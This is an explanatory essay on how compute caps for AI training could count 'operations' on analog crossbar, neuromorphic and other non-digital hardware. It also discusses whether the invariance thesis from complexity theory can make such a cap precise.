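Checking operations against memory traffic would fail for in-memory computing, where a chip does its arithmetic inside the memory, because the parameters never leave it. The analog version raises a more basic difficulty for a cap, because the chip gets the result of thousands of multiplications and additions from one physical event with no identifiable separate steps.

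### One read of a resistor grid

The usual device is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a small resistor at every crossing. Each resistor stores one matrix entry as its conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The chip applies a voltage to each input wire in proportion to one entry of the input vector. The current through each resistor is its conductance times the voltage (Ohm's law), and currents that meet on a wire add up (Kirchhoff's current law). Each output current therefore represents one entry of the matrix-vector product, as *Emerging Nonvolatile Memories for Machine Learning* (2023) explains.

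For the four-by-four matrix, the first output is

I1 = G11·V1 + G12·V2 + G13·V3 + G14·V4

With conductances of 10, 20, 30 and 5 microsiemens and voltages of 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.1 volts, the current on one output wire is 1 + 4 + 0 + 0.5 = 5.5 microamperes. The other three outputs appear at the same time. Conductances can't be negative, so chips use separate resistors for positive and negative entries and subtract the results. An analog-to-digital converter on each output wire then turns the current into a number.

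A cap could count the read as one step, count the conversions, or count the operations a digital chip would need for the same product. For a grid with 256 rows and 256 columns the results are far apart:

| Unit | Count for one matrix-vector product | Equivalent digital operations allowed by a cap of 10^24 units |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | 1 | 1.3 × 10^29 |
| Output conversions | 256 | 5.1 × 10^26 |
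| Multiply-accumulates | 65,536 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Equivalent digital operations | 131,072 | 1.0 × 10^24 |

A cap on the number of reads would barely limit computation on an analog grid, and it would get looser as grids grew, because a grid with 512 rows and columns does four times as much work per read as one with 256.

Conversions are a better candidate, because converters are distinct circuits whose use a chip could log. But *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes an "ADC wall", where conversion takes more energy and chip area than the analog computation itself. Designers would therefore like to pass values from layer to layer in analog form and convert only at the end. In a network of 100 equal layers, that would cut conversions to a hundredth without removing any matrix products.

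Conversions also differ in resolution. *Efficient Nonlinear Function Approximation in Analog Resistive Crossbars for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) reports 31 trillion operations per second per watt with 5-bit converters, 60 trillion with 4-bit converters and 114 trillion with 3-bit converters. Dropping one bit nearly doubles the efficiency but makes the result of each operation less precise.

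### What analog chips have achieved

IBM's HERMES chip stores about 4.2 million matrix entries in 64 crossbars of 256 by 256, each with 256 converters. It uses phase-change memory, whose conductance depends on how much of the material is crystalline. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) reports a measured peak of 63.1 trillion operations per second (TOPS) at 9.76 TOPS/W when the chip does each product in a single read. The accuracy tests used a more precise mode that takes four reads per product and reaches only 2.48 TOPS/W. In that mode, the chip correctly classified 92.81% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, compared with 93.67% for the same network in software.

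MEGATRON, a more recent chip from the University of Bologna, STMicroelectronics and others, is about 3.4 millimetres on each side and stores 2 million entries at an effective precision of 4 bits, in eight layers of 512 by 512. *MEGATRON* (Nadalini, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.5 TOPS/W with 8-bit inputs for a steady stream of vectors, and 18.9 for one vector at a time. It also gives 1,840 TOPS/W, which is the 57.5 figure restated in 1-bit operations (57.5 × 8 × 4). The highest of these three figures for the same array is almost a hundred times the lowest.

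The evidence of accuracy is weaker for MEGATRON than for IBM's chip. Nadalini and colleagues simulated a language model with 135 million parameters, adding noise based on measurements of the hardware, and found no significant loss of accuracy on three tests. They had to use a simulation because a single layer of the model has 3.5 million parameters, more than the chip can hold. Storing a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 17,000 HERMES chips.

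Analog hardware matters mainly for caps on running models. Le Gallo and colleagues trained all their networks in software before writing them to the chip, so a training cap would have counted that work as usual. Training on the chip itself is difficult because repeated writing wears out the resistors and the backward pass needs extra circuits, whose imperfections distort the corrections to the weights.

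One way around this is equilibrium propagation, which Ulmann and colleagues describe. The circuit settles into a stable state for a given input, then settles again while a weak force nudges its outputs towards the right answer. Each resistor's correction depends only on the difference between the squared voltages across it in the two states. If this worked at scale, there would be no separate backward pass to count, and the factor of six in the Commission's formula would no longer be justified.

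### Spiking chips and synaptic operations

Neuromorphic hardware copies some feature of the brain, and the best-known kind uses spikes. A spiking neuron keeps a running total that slowly leaks away. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike, a signal that is either present or absent, and resets. A synaptic operation is the delivery of one spike over one connection, which adds the connection's weight to the receiving neuron's total.

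If only the second input of the four-by-four matrix spikes, the chip adds w12, w22, w32 and w42 to four totals. That takes four additions and no multiplications, compared with 32 operations for the ordinary method. If no input spikes, the chip does no synaptic operations. This resembles skipping zeros on a digital chip, except that the zeros depend on the data, so a developer can't know the exact number of operations before the run.

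*NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) is a set of tests and metrics that researchers from dozens of institutions designed for neuromorphic systems. It counts synaptic operations in three ways. The "dense" count includes every connection, active or not. The other two leave out operations with a zero input or a zero weight. "Effective MACs" (multiply-accumulates) covers inputs that can take many values, and "effective ACs" (accumulates) covers inputs that are only 0 or 1, which need only an addition. The benchmark reports each count per execution of the model, along with how many executions a second the task needs.

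That last figure can reverse a comparison. In one test of spoken-word recognition, a conventional network processes a whole one-second recording at once, while a spiking network processes it in 5-millisecond slices.

| | Conventional network | Spiking network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 100 words learned first | 97.1% | 93.5% |
| Executions per recording | 1 | 200 |
| Dense operations per execution | 25.9 million | 3.4 million |
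| Effective operations per execution | 7.9 million MACs | 0.37 million accumulates |
| Effective operations per recording | 7.9 million MACs | 73 million accumulates |

The spiking network appears to need about a twentieth as much computation per execution, but it does about nine times as many effective operations per recording. If a MAC counts as two operations, it does five times as many. In another test, both kinds of network predict a monkey's finger movements from brain signals, running 250 times a second and scoring equally well. The spiking network needs 276 accumulates per execution, and the conventional one needs 3,836 MACs.

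The figure of 276 is probably too low as a measure of work. Yik and colleagues leave out the work of updating each neuron, including the leak and the reset, because it depends on the circuit. In a network with so few spikes, those updates could easily outnumber the synaptic operations. Yik and colleagues have also defined the metrics only for digital chips that work in time steps, and not yet for analog or continuous-time hardware.

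Intel's Hala Point, announced in April 2024, shows how much a measurement can depend on which operations are counted. It combines 1,152 chips, has up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion connections, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel rated it at 380 trillion synaptic operations per second, and at 20 quadrillion operations per second for conventional neural networks. The higher figure presumably includes work that the chips skip. The machine would need 83 years to reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations at the lower rate, and about 19 months at the higher one.

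Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab have since built Darwin Monkey. *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) describes it as simulating billions of neurons on about as much power as a household uses. But the number of neurons is a poor measure of computation, because a neuron that never spikes does almost none.

It is unclear what to count when the hardware is made of living cells. In August 2026 the National University of Singapore and two companies unveiled a server rack with 20 units, each containing about 800,000 human neurons grown from stem cells. Electrodes stimulate the cells and read their responses. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) notes that nobody has published a benchmark of how much computational work the rack can do. An inspector could count the electrical signals going in and out, but could not measure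 what the cells do in between.

### Exact real numbers and noise

Theorists have also studied idealised analog machines, partly to find out whether they could do more than digital ones. Much of this work concerns recurrent neural networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) summarises how what these networks can compute depends on their weights. With integer weights, they are equivalent to finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and no other memory. With fractions as weights, they can simulate any Turing machine step by step.

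Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that recurrent neural networks with exact real weights can compute things no Turing machine can, because one real number can hold infinitely many digits. Suppose a weight is 0.1011… in binary. The network doubles it to get 1.011…, reads the 1 to the left of the point, subtracts it, and repeats the process to get each further digit. If the digits encode which computer programs eventually stop, a question no algorithm can answer in general, the network can read the answers from the weight.

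The advantage remains when the network has limited time. According to *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), Siegelmann and Sontag proved that in polynomial time these networks solve the problems in the class P/poly, which a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time if given a hint of polynomial length. The hint may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself, and it can be arbitrarily hard to find. For a cap, this would be unlimited number packing, since one operation on an exact real number could stand for any amount of work.

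Real circuits are noisy, and noise removes this power. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen added a particular type of noise to an analog model and found that it could recognise only regular languages, the patterns that finite automata recognise. According to Ben-Hur and Roitershtein's *On Probabilistic Analog Automata*, Maass and Sontag found that under noise similar to a bell curve, a network recognises only a smaller class, the definite languages, in which the answer depends on a fixed number of the most recent inputs. Roughly, noise blurs neighbouring values together, so the machine can distinguish only a limited number of levels in a signal of limited size. Weights on IBM's chip have 3 or 4 bits of precision, or 8 to 16 levels.

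According to these results, a noisy analog machine is less powerful than a Turing machine, but so is every real digital computer, because it has a finite memory and therefore a finite number of states. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, the computer scientist Olivier Bournez explains that analog machines that must tolerate arbitrarily small disturbances have exactly the power of Turing machines. He adds that the precision an analog machine has to maintain corresponds to a Turing machine's memory. An analog device therefore can't escape a cap by computing something that digital machines can't, though it might compute the same things in fewer countable steps.

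### Why elapsed time is the wrong measure

Some analog computers have no steps even in principle. Engineers connect circuits that add, multiply and integrate (accumulate a signal over time) so that the voltages obey a differential equation, and the circuit produces the solution continuously. Running time is a poor substitute for a step count because an operator can shorten it without changing the calculation.

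Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2016), in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations*, give a simple example. Take a system that follows

y′ = f(y)

where y′ is the rate at which y changes. Now add a variable z that starts at 1:

y′ = f(y)·z and z′ = z

The new variable z grows as e^t, so y passes through the same values as before at an increasing speed. After 10 seconds, it has reached the point the original system would reach in about 22,000 seconds (e^10 − 1), or about six hours. After 20 seconds, it has reached the point the original would reach in about 15 years. With another choice of z, a computation of any length fits into a fixed time.

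Bournez and colleagues therefore measure the length of the solution curve, the distance that the point made up of all the variables travels:

length = ∫ |y′(t)| dt

Here y stands for all the variables together. Speeding up a system doesn't change the length of its path. For example, a point that moves around a circle ten times as fast still traces the same circle. The trick with z doesn't help either, because z has to travel from 1 to about 22,000 in the first 10 seconds, and that distance counts toward the path length.

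One way to measure an analog computation is by the length of the curve its variables trace. A Turing machine can decide a problem in polynomial time if and only if some polynomial differential equation can decide it with a curve of polynomial length. The variables must also keep moving at a minimum speed, so that a machine can't take exponentially long to cover a short distance.

Real analog computers can run the same program at different speeds, within limits. Ulmann and colleagues give a time-scaling factor, the speed at which an analog computer integrates, of about 100 to 10,000 for one manufacturer's machines and over a million for some single-chip systems. A cap in machine-hours would therefore allow 10,000 times as much computation on the fastest of these as on the slowest.

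Curve length would be awkward to use in a cap. On a physical machine it would be something like the total swing of all the voltages, which an engineer could halve by running the same problem at half the voltage. The signals would then be closer to the noise, so a usable unit would presumably have to divide the length by the size of the noise. Nobody seems to have built a meter for this. The theorem also guarantees that curve length agrees with the number of digital steps only up to a polynomial.

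### Whether "integer or floating-point operations" covers analog machines

The thresholds in California, New York and Illinois count "integer or floating-point operations". IBM's chip takes 8-bit integers as inputs and its converters produce 12-bit integers, but the multiplication in between uses only voltage pulses, conductances and currents. On a literal reading, only the digital work that follows would count. Each output goes through roughly three floating-point multiply-adds that correct and scale it, or about 1,500 operations for a product that takes a digital chip 131,072, so a developer would report about 1% of the work. The EU's definition has the same gap, since the currents are not floating-point numbers. Both definitions would also exclude a quantum computer's basic operations, which act on neither kind of number.

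A regulator could argue for a broader reading, since the array takes in and outputs integers and so arguably performs an integer calculation by unusual means. Manufacturers rate these chips in operations per second, and the Commission's hardware formula needs little more than such a rating. The formula would work in practice, but the text of the law would support a developer who objected. Under today's thresholds the gap does little harm, because nobody trains leading models on analog chips. A treaty that caps computation would be better if it mentioned analog hardware explicitly.

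These chips are easier to rate under export controls. Total processing performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the wider input, which is 8 bits here, so the imprecision of the analog weights doesn't affect it. At 63.1 trillion operations per second, the HERMES chip would have a rating of about 505, around a thirtieth of the H100's.

### Counting the equivalent digital operations

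One way to meter an analog machine is to count the digital operations needed to match its output at a stated accuracy. This works well for a crossbar. Le Gallo and colleagues found their chip about as precise as a digital engine with 8-bit inputs and outputs and weights of 3 to 4 bits. The plain count is 131,072 operations per matrix-vector product, whatever the accuracy. The count in bit operations is between 1.6 and 2.1 million, depending on whether the weights are treated as 3-bit or 4-bit. Because the conductances drift over time and the errors grow, a count that depends steeply on bit precision would be lower for a chip programmed last month than for a freshly programmed one.

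The rule must also specify which output has to match. If only the final score had to match, a developer could look for the smallest digital network that classifies 92.81% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly and report that network's operations instead. Requiring a match for each matrix product is safer.

Counting an analog circuit's work as the equivalent number of digital operations is harder when the circuit does something other than multiply. If amplifiers feed a crossbar's outputs back into it, the circuit settles on the solution x of the equations Ax = b in one step. For 256 equations, elimination, the standard digital method, takes about 11 million operations. An iterative method takes about 131,000 per round, and the number of rounds depends on the matrix and the accuracy required. With ten rounds the total is about 1.3 million, so one settling of the circuit could count as 1.3 million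 or 11 million operations.

Simulating a continuous system gives even less stable totals. Ulmann and colleagues compare an analog circuit for x′ = −x with a short program that uses the simplest digital method, which takes three operations per time step. With steps of 0.01, the program takes 300 operations to reach t = 1, with an error of about 0.002. With steps of 0.001, it takes 3,000 operations and the error is ten times smaller. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method needs about 170 operations for an error of 0.0000003. To fix the count, a rule would therefore have to name the algorithm as well as the accuracy, and be revised whenever somebody found a better algorithm.

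Rating a chip by comparing its speed with a known chip's avoids naming an algorithm but gives strange results. The Indian Express' *How Chinese researchers just mapped human brain 478 times faster* describes a chip from Peking University that uses the drift of phase-change memory as part of the calculation. It was 50 to 478 times as fast as an Nvidia A100 at reconstructing the surface of the brain, depending on the task. Multiplying by the A100's peak speed would rate the chip at 1.6 × 10^16 to 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 16 to 150 H100s. More likely, the A100 ran far below its peak on these tasks. For the rack of living neurons, no known digital program even reproduces the output.

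For the neural networks an AI cap would cover, the difficulty of identifying a step is mostly avoidable. Counting the parameters each token uses gives the same total for an analog crossbar as for an H100. That total is harder to check on analog hardware, because engineers often have to fine-tune a network to the imperfections of one chip, and Ulmann and colleagues note that its weights then can't simply be copied to another. To confirm what a declared model does, an inspector would have to test it on the developer's own hardware.

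## The invariance thesis: when models of computation agree up to a polynomial

Each kind of hardware so far has needed its own rule for converting its steps into those of a digital chip. The invariance thesis, from complexity theory, is a general claim about such conversions. As Slot and van Emde Boas (1984) stated it in *On Tape Versus Core*, any reasonable machine can simulate any other with polynomial overhead in time, using at most a fixed multiple of the original machine's memory.

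One machine simulates another if it produces the same output for every input, usually by imitating the other machine's steps in order. *Beta Reduction is Invariant, Indeed* (Accattoli and Dal Lago, 2018) uses a weaker version of the invariance thesis that drops the condition on memory. A cap on steps needs only this weaker version.

Many writers equate the invariance thesis with the extended Church–Turing thesis. The original Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can compute by following fixed rules, however long it takes. The extended version adds that the overhead is at most polynomial. Cuffaro (2021), in *The Philosophy of Quantum Computing*, distinguishes the invariance thesis from the extended thesis, which he takes to be that a Turing machine that can flip coins can solve in polynomial time any problem that some reasonable machine can solve in polynomial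 time. The invariance thesis is stronger because it covers every pair of reasonable machines.

The Cobham–Edmonds thesis says that the problems people can feasibly solve by computation are those in the class P, which a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. The thesis relies on invariance, since otherwise P might differ from machine to machine. Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds suggested the idea separately in 1965, the year Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns founded complexity theory by counting the steps of Turing machines in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*. According to *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026), both men remarked on how hard it is to decide what counts as a single step of an algorithm.

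### Where the overheads come from

A Turing machine can have several tapes, each with its own head. A one-tape machine can simulate it by dividing its tape into parallel tracks, one for each original tape, and marking where each head stands. For each original step, the single head sweeps over the used part of the tape to collect the marked symbols, then sweeps back to update them. After T steps no original head has moved more than T cells from its start, so a sweep takes on the order of T steps and the whole simulation takes on the order of T² steps.

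The quadratic slowdown from using one tape instead of two is unavoidable in general, because checking for palindromes, words that read the same in both directions, requires it. A machine with two tapes can copy the word onto the second tape, rewind one head, and compare the two copies in opposite directions, which takes about 3n steps for n letters, or 3,000 for 1,000 letters. With one tape, the obvious method is to zigzag between the two ends, checking and erasing a pair of letters on each pass, which takes about n²/4 steps, or 250,000 for the same word.

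No one-tape method is much faster. Suppose the input words consist of m binary digits w, then m zeros, then w backwards. When the head crosses a boundary between two cells in the middle stretch, it carries information only in its internal state, and the machine has a fixed number of states. Each word therefore produces a sequence of states in which the head crosses a given boundary. If two different words produced the same sequence, you could join the left part of one to the right part of the other, and the machine would behave as before on each side and accept a word that isn't a palindrome. All 2^m words therefore need different sequences, so most of the sequences have a length at least proportional to m. This holds at each of the roughly m boundaries in the middle stretch, so the total is at least on the order of m² steps.

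A second tape removes most of the overhead. In *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (1966), Fred Hennie and Stearns showed that two tapes can simulate any number of tapes in on the order of T log T steps. Moving a head one cell to the right is equivalent to holding it still and sliding the tape to the left, so the simulator keeps all the scanned symbols in one place and slides the tapes. To avoid moving a whole tape each time, it divides each one into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on cells on either side of the head, and keeps the blocks partly empty. It uses its second tape as scratch space for copying blocks. Most slides disturb only the nearest blocks. A slide that reaches a block of 2^i cells takes on the order of 2^i steps, but leaves enough slack for about 2^i more slides before another has to go that far. Each block size therefore adds on the order of T steps, and there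 are about log T sizes.

For random-access machines, the overhead depends on how instructions are counted. At unit cost, every instruction counts as one step. At logarithmic cost, an instruction counts as many steps as there are digits in the numbers and register addresses it handles. A Turing machine can simulate the logarithmic-cost version by keeping a list of every value written so far, each with its register number. Each digit in the list was counted as a step when it was written, so after T steps the list is at most on the order of T cells long. The Turing machine reads a register by scanning the list for that register's latest entry, and T scans take on the order of T² steps.

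If each instruction counts as one unit of time and the machine can add but not multiply, a number can grow by one binary digit per instruction. After T instructions, the list can hold T numbers of T digits each, so scanning it T times takes on the order of T³ steps, the figure Ladha and colleagues give for random-access machines.

| Original machine | Simulating machine | Steps needed for T original steps, up to a constant factor |
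|---|---|---|
| Turing machine, several tapes | Turing machine, one tape | T² |
| Turing machine, several tapes | Turing machine, two tapes | T log T |
| Random-access machine, logarithmic cost | Turing machine, several tapes | T² |
| Random-access machine, unit cost, no multiplication | Turing machine, several tapes | T³ |
| Turing machine, several tapes | Random-access machine, logarithmic cost | T log T |

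Exponents multiply when one simulation runs inside another. Simulating a unit-cost random-access machine on a multitape Turing machine, and that machine on a one-tape Turing machine, gives (T³)², or T⁶, which is still polynomial. A thesis that allowed only a constant-factor slowdown would fail even for ordinary machines. According to *On Superlinear Lower Bounds in Complexity Theory*, linear time on a multitape Turing machine may be as much as quadratically weaker than linear time on other reasonable machines.

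### Counting steps in the lambda calculus

Alonzo Church devised the lambda calculus in the 1930s, and it underlies functional programming languages. It has no tape or registers. A program is an expression made of variables, functions and applications of functions to arguments. The function λx.M takes an argument x and returns M. The only kind of step, a beta step, turns (λx.M)N into M with N written in place of every x, so (λx.yxx)N becomes yNN.

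A beta step copies N as many times as x occurs in M, and N can be any size. Accattoli and Dal Lago describe a family of short expressions in which every step doubles the length of the result, so after 50 steps it has more than 10^15 symbols. A Turing machine couldn't write out these results in time polynomial in the number of steps, which suggests that the number of beta steps is a poor measure of work.

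Dal Lago and Martini, in *An Invariant Cost Model for the Lambda Calculus*, solved the problem by changing how steps are counted. Each step counts as the increase in the expression's length, with a minimum of 1, and the total also includes the length of the starting expression. The doubling program's total for n steps is then about 2^n. They proved that, under this measure, Turing machines and the call-by-value lambda calculus, in which a program fully evaluates an argument before using it, can simulate each other with polynomial overhead.

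Accattoli and Dal Lago later proved that the plain count works after all for the full lambda calculus, provided the program always carries out the leftmost, outermost step available. Their simulator stores N once and uses pointers to it, making a real copy only when the copy will contribute to a later step. The final result stays in this compressed form, so the simulator avoids the exponential work of writing it out.

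Some ways of counting steps greatly understate the work done. In the lambda calculus, Jean-Jacques Lévy's "optimal" strategy performs many related beta steps at once. Some expressions finish in a polynomial number of these parallel steps, but the work required grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

*The Weak Call-By-Value λ-Calculus is Reasonable for Both Time and Space* (Forster, Kunze and Roth, 2019) settled the question of memory for a version of the calculus close to real functional languages. It measures time by the number of beta steps and space by the size of the largest expression. Copying every expression in full keeps memory within a constant factor but can take exponential time. Using pointers keeps time polynomial but takes extra space, since n pointers need about log n digits each. The paper's simulator therefore starts by copying and switches to pointers once the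 expressions are so large that the pointers would fit in the same space. The result covers programs that answer true or false, which is enough for most of complexity theory.

A step in the lambda calculus can look as if it does an unlimited amount of work, but it can still be a fair unit for a cap because another machine can get the same answer with only polynomial overhead.

### Machines that escape the thesis

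Counting an addition as one step is safe because adding a number to itself makes it only one binary digit longer. Squaring a number roughly doubles its length, so thirty squarings starting from 2 give a number of about a billion binary digits. The next instruction can process all of those digits and still count as only one step. A real chip limits this kind of number packing because its word length is fixed.

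A machine that can also apply integer division and bit-by-bit logic to such numbers can test every combination of many true-or-false variables at once. Two variables have four combinations, and the binary numbers 0101 (5) and 0011 (3) list the values of x1 and x2 in each. The machine gets these numbers by division, as 15/3 and 15/5. To check whether, for every value of x2, some value of x1 makes exactly one of the two variables true, it first compares the numbers digit by digit with one instruction. The result is 0110, with a 1 for each combination that works. Each half of the result covers one value of x2. The machine shifts the result by one place and combines it with the original to check each half for a 1, then uses a second shift to confirm that both halves have one, so the answer is yes.

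With 100 variables the numbers have 2^100 digits, but the machine needs only several hundred instructions plus a few for each symbol in the formula. PSPACE is the class of problems a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. Every problem in it converts in polynomial time into a question of this type, with a chain of "for every" and "there is". Hartmanis and Janos Simon showed in 1974 that a machine with unit-cost multiplication can therefore solve all of PSPACE in polynomial time, which most theorists believe ordinary computers can't do.

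In 1979 Adi Shamir showed that such a machine can factor a number N in a number of arithmetic steps proportional to the number of digits in N. His method relies partly on a fast way to calculate factorials. For example, the middle digit of 11^4 = 14,641 is 6, which gives 4! = 6 × 2! × 2! = 24. In a large enough base, where the digits don't carry into one another, the same method gets from k! to (2k)! in a few steps. If k! and N have a common factor greater than 1, then N has a prime factor no larger than k, so the machine can find the smallest prime factor by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For the 2,048-bit numbers used in encryption, the intermediate results would have more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

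Neither result holds under logarithmic cost, because the thirtieth squaring alone takes around a billion steps. Accattoli and Dal Lago point out that a random-access machine with built-in multiplication needs logarithmic cost to satisfy the thesis.

Unlimited parallelism causes a similar failure. If every processor can start another one at each step, there are 2^T processors after T steps, and these machines can also solve PSPACE problems in polynomial time if only elapsed steps are counted. Van Emde Boas put them in a "second machine class". Cuffaro considers them unreasonable because no finite physical system could be one. Counting only elapsed steps would also treat 100,000 chips as one. A cap can avoid the problem by counting the steps of all processors together, since a single processor can do their work in turns with some extra steps for bookkeeping.

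Quantum computers are a more serious exception because engineers can build them, at least on a small scale. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors integers in polynomial time, while the best classical method known takes a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits. Nobody has proved that a fast classical method doesn't exist, so quantum computers are only a probable counterexample. Ladha and colleagues note that the best known classical simulation of a general quantum computation takes exponential time. They also report that the computer scientists Leonid Levin and Gil Kalai doubt that anyone can build a quantum computer that works at scale, and that both connect their doubts with the extended Church–Turing thesis.

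Cuffaro concludes that there are two families of reasonable machines, one classical and one quantum. There are several designs for quantum computers, and each can simulate the others with polynomial overhead, just as classical machines can simulate one another. He proposes keeping invariance as a way to sort machines into families, but no longer claiming that it holds across all of them.

### Whether "reasonable" is circular

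The thesis covers only "reasonable" machines, a term theorists rarely define. According to Ladha and colleagues, in practice a model counts as reasonable if someone has proved that a deterministic Turing machine can simulate it with polynomial overhead. Under that definition, the thesis is true by construction and has no empirical content.

Defining reasonable machines as those that could physically exist gives the thesis some content, but it also means the thesis could be false. It is false if large quantum computers are possible and factoring is as hard for classical machines as it seems.

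Ladha and colleagues argue that any precise and independent definition of a "reasonable" model would have to settle major open problems. A nondeterministic Turing machine can guess at each step and accepts if some series of guesses succeeds. If it were reasonable, then by the thesis an ordinary machine could simulate it in polynomial time, and P would equal NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. They add that showing it to be unreasonable would prove that P and NP differ. This half of the argument depends on their own definition, in which a model is reasonable if its step count is polynomially related to the time some physical machine would take for the same task. Rejecting the nondeterministic machine simply because no device always guesses right doesn't prove anything about P and NP.

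Dershowitz and Falkovich (2012), in *A Formalization and Proof of the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, avoid the circularity by starting from the logician Yuri Gurevich's axioms about algorithms. An algorithm moves through a sequence of states, and each state determines the next. The states are mathematical structures with a fixed, finite vocabulary, and the choice of symbols to represent the data makes no difference. A fixed, finite set of expressions determines what changes at each step, so no step can examine or alter an unlimited amount of data. They also require the starting state to contain nothing uncomputable, which rules out hiding answers in the initial data.

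They also specify how much computation a step counts as. If an algorithm uses decimal multiplication as a built-in operation, they count the single-digit operations that carry it out.

The proof stores all the algorithm's data as one diagram in which repeated parts appear only once. The expression f(c,c), for example, has two nodes, f and c, with two arrows between them. Each step adds at most a constant number of nodes, so after i steps on an input of size n the diagram has on the order of n + i nodes. A random-access machine can carry out each step in time proportional to the size of the diagram, so T steps take time on the order of n + nT + T². A Turing machine can then simulate the random-access machine.

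Dershowitz and Falkovich combine a quadratic simulation with a cubic one and describe the total overhead on a one-tape Turing machine as quintic. Composing the two gives T⁶, not T⁵, unless the small memory of their simulation allows a better bound. The overhead is polynomial either way. Their paper is an extended abstract that states several intermediate results without proof.

The axioms exclude all the exceptions above. The pricing rule excludes fast multiplication, the limit on each step excludes unlimited parallelism, and the determinism requirement excludes quantum computers and coin flips. Dershowitz and Falkovich state that their result covers only sequential, deterministic algorithms that don't interact with anything while they run. For these algorithms, they show that the thesis follows from a limit on the work in each step, a much clearer condition than "reasonable". A training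 run on thousands of chips isn't sequential, but the theorem can cover it if one processor performs the chips' operations one at a time.

In July 2026, Ladha and colleagues tried to establish the Cobham–Edmonds thesis in the same spirit. Turing justified his machine by imagining a clerk who calculates with pen and paper. They give the clerk only a feasible amount of paper and time, and arrive at a Turing machine with a time limit. They similarly adapt an argument by Turing's student Robin Gandy about mechanical devices, in which information can't travel instantly, and one by the philosopher Saul Kripke that treats calculation as logical deduction. All three lead to some limit on time, but none shows that the limit has to be polynomial. Their version of Gandy's argument has to assume that if a number of steps is feasible, so is its square.

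They argue that nobody should expect a routine philosophical argument to do better. An argument strong enough to pick out P for the clerk without a coin should also pick out BPP, the problems solvable in polynomial time with coin flips and a small chance of error, for the clerk with one. It would then also have to show whether the coin helps, which is the open question of whether P equals BPP, although most theorists now think they are equal.

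This uncertainty doesn't affect a cap on steps. A cap sets a number and doesn't classify problems as feasible or infeasible, so it doesn't need the Cobham–Edmonds thesis. It also doesn't need a definition of "reasonable" if its drafters can cite a proven simulation between the particular machines they want to cover.

### The exact consequence for a cap

Let A and B be two machines, and suppose B can simulate any computation of T steps on A in at most T^c steps. Write A(T) for everything A can compute in at most T steps, and B(T) for everything B can. Then

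A(T) ⊆ B(T^c)

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. A cap of T on machine A therefore allows nothing on A that a cap of T^c on machine B would forbid.

For example, A could be a two-tape Turing machine and B a one-tape machine, with c = 2. Under a cap of a million steps, the two-tape machine can check whether words of up to about 333,000 letters are palindromes. The one-tape machine, which has to zigzag between the two ends of the word, manages only about 2,000 letters under the same cap. Squaring the cap to 10^12 steps raises its limit to about 2 million letters, so it can then check every word the two-tape machine could.

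The inclusion runs in one direction, so B may be able to do much more under a cap of T^c than A can under a cap of T, as is the case here. If A can also simulate B, with exponent d, then B(T^c) ⊆ A(T^(cd)), which limits how much more B can do.

The statement assumes that somebody has proved the simulation for these two machines, with a known exponent. The proof must hold at the size of the cap, not just for sufficiently long computations. Simulation theorems usually leave a constant factor a unspecified, and the cap on B then has to be a × T^c. Both caps must count steps as the proof does, so that an operation on long numbers counts for more than one on short numbers wherever the proof requires it, and both must add up the steps of all processors. B also needs enough memory for the simulation. A Turing machine always has enough because its tape is unlimited, but a real computer might not.

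The statement also concerns what a machine could compute, not how many steps a particular program takes. A developer who moves a program from A to B may write a better version for B that takes far fewer than T^c steps. When A is a quantum computer and B is a conventional one, nobody has found an exponent c that works.

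## Whether agreement up to a polynomial is precise enough for a cap

Suppose a treaty allows 10^25 steps on one machine, and it has only been proved that this machine and a second one can simulate each other with quadratic overhead. The equivalent limit on the second machine could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^12 steps, the square root of 10^25, to 10^50, the square of 10^25. One H100 performs 3 × 10^12 16-bit operations in about three milliseconds. A hundred million H100s would take more than two billion times the age of the universe to perform 10^50.

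The overhead is much smaller when a simulation takes on the order of T log T steps, as when a two-tape Turing machine simulates one with more tapes. For 10^25 steps, it multiplies the count by about 83 (the base-2 logarithm of 10^25) and by a constant that depends on the details of the simulation. Even without the constant, a factor of 83 is too large for a legal cap to ignore.

### Why the thesis doesn't fix a number

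The argument that the invariance thesis can't make a cap well defined has four premises:

1. A cap is one number, applied to one finite computation.
2. To apply it to a different kind of machine, a regulator has to convert that number into another one.
3. The thesis guarantees that some polynomial limits the overhead, but not which one.
4. Some polynomial connects any two numbers a regulator might choose. To get from 10^25 to 10^40, for example, it is enough to multiply by 10^15, which is only a linear overhead.

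If all four are true, the thesis is compatible with every possible conversion and so can't help a regulator pick one.

The fourth premise is arithmetic and the third follows from the wording of the thesis, but someone could challenge the other two. Complexity theorists count steps for a whole family of inputs. If a machine takes on the order of n² steps to check a word of n letters, that describes how the count grows with word length, not the count for any particular word. A defender of the thesis could treat training as a family too, with one member for each combination of parameter count and token count, as the Commission's formula, 6 × P × D, does. But the formula is useful to a regulator because it includes the factor of six, which agreement up to a polynomial does not preserve.

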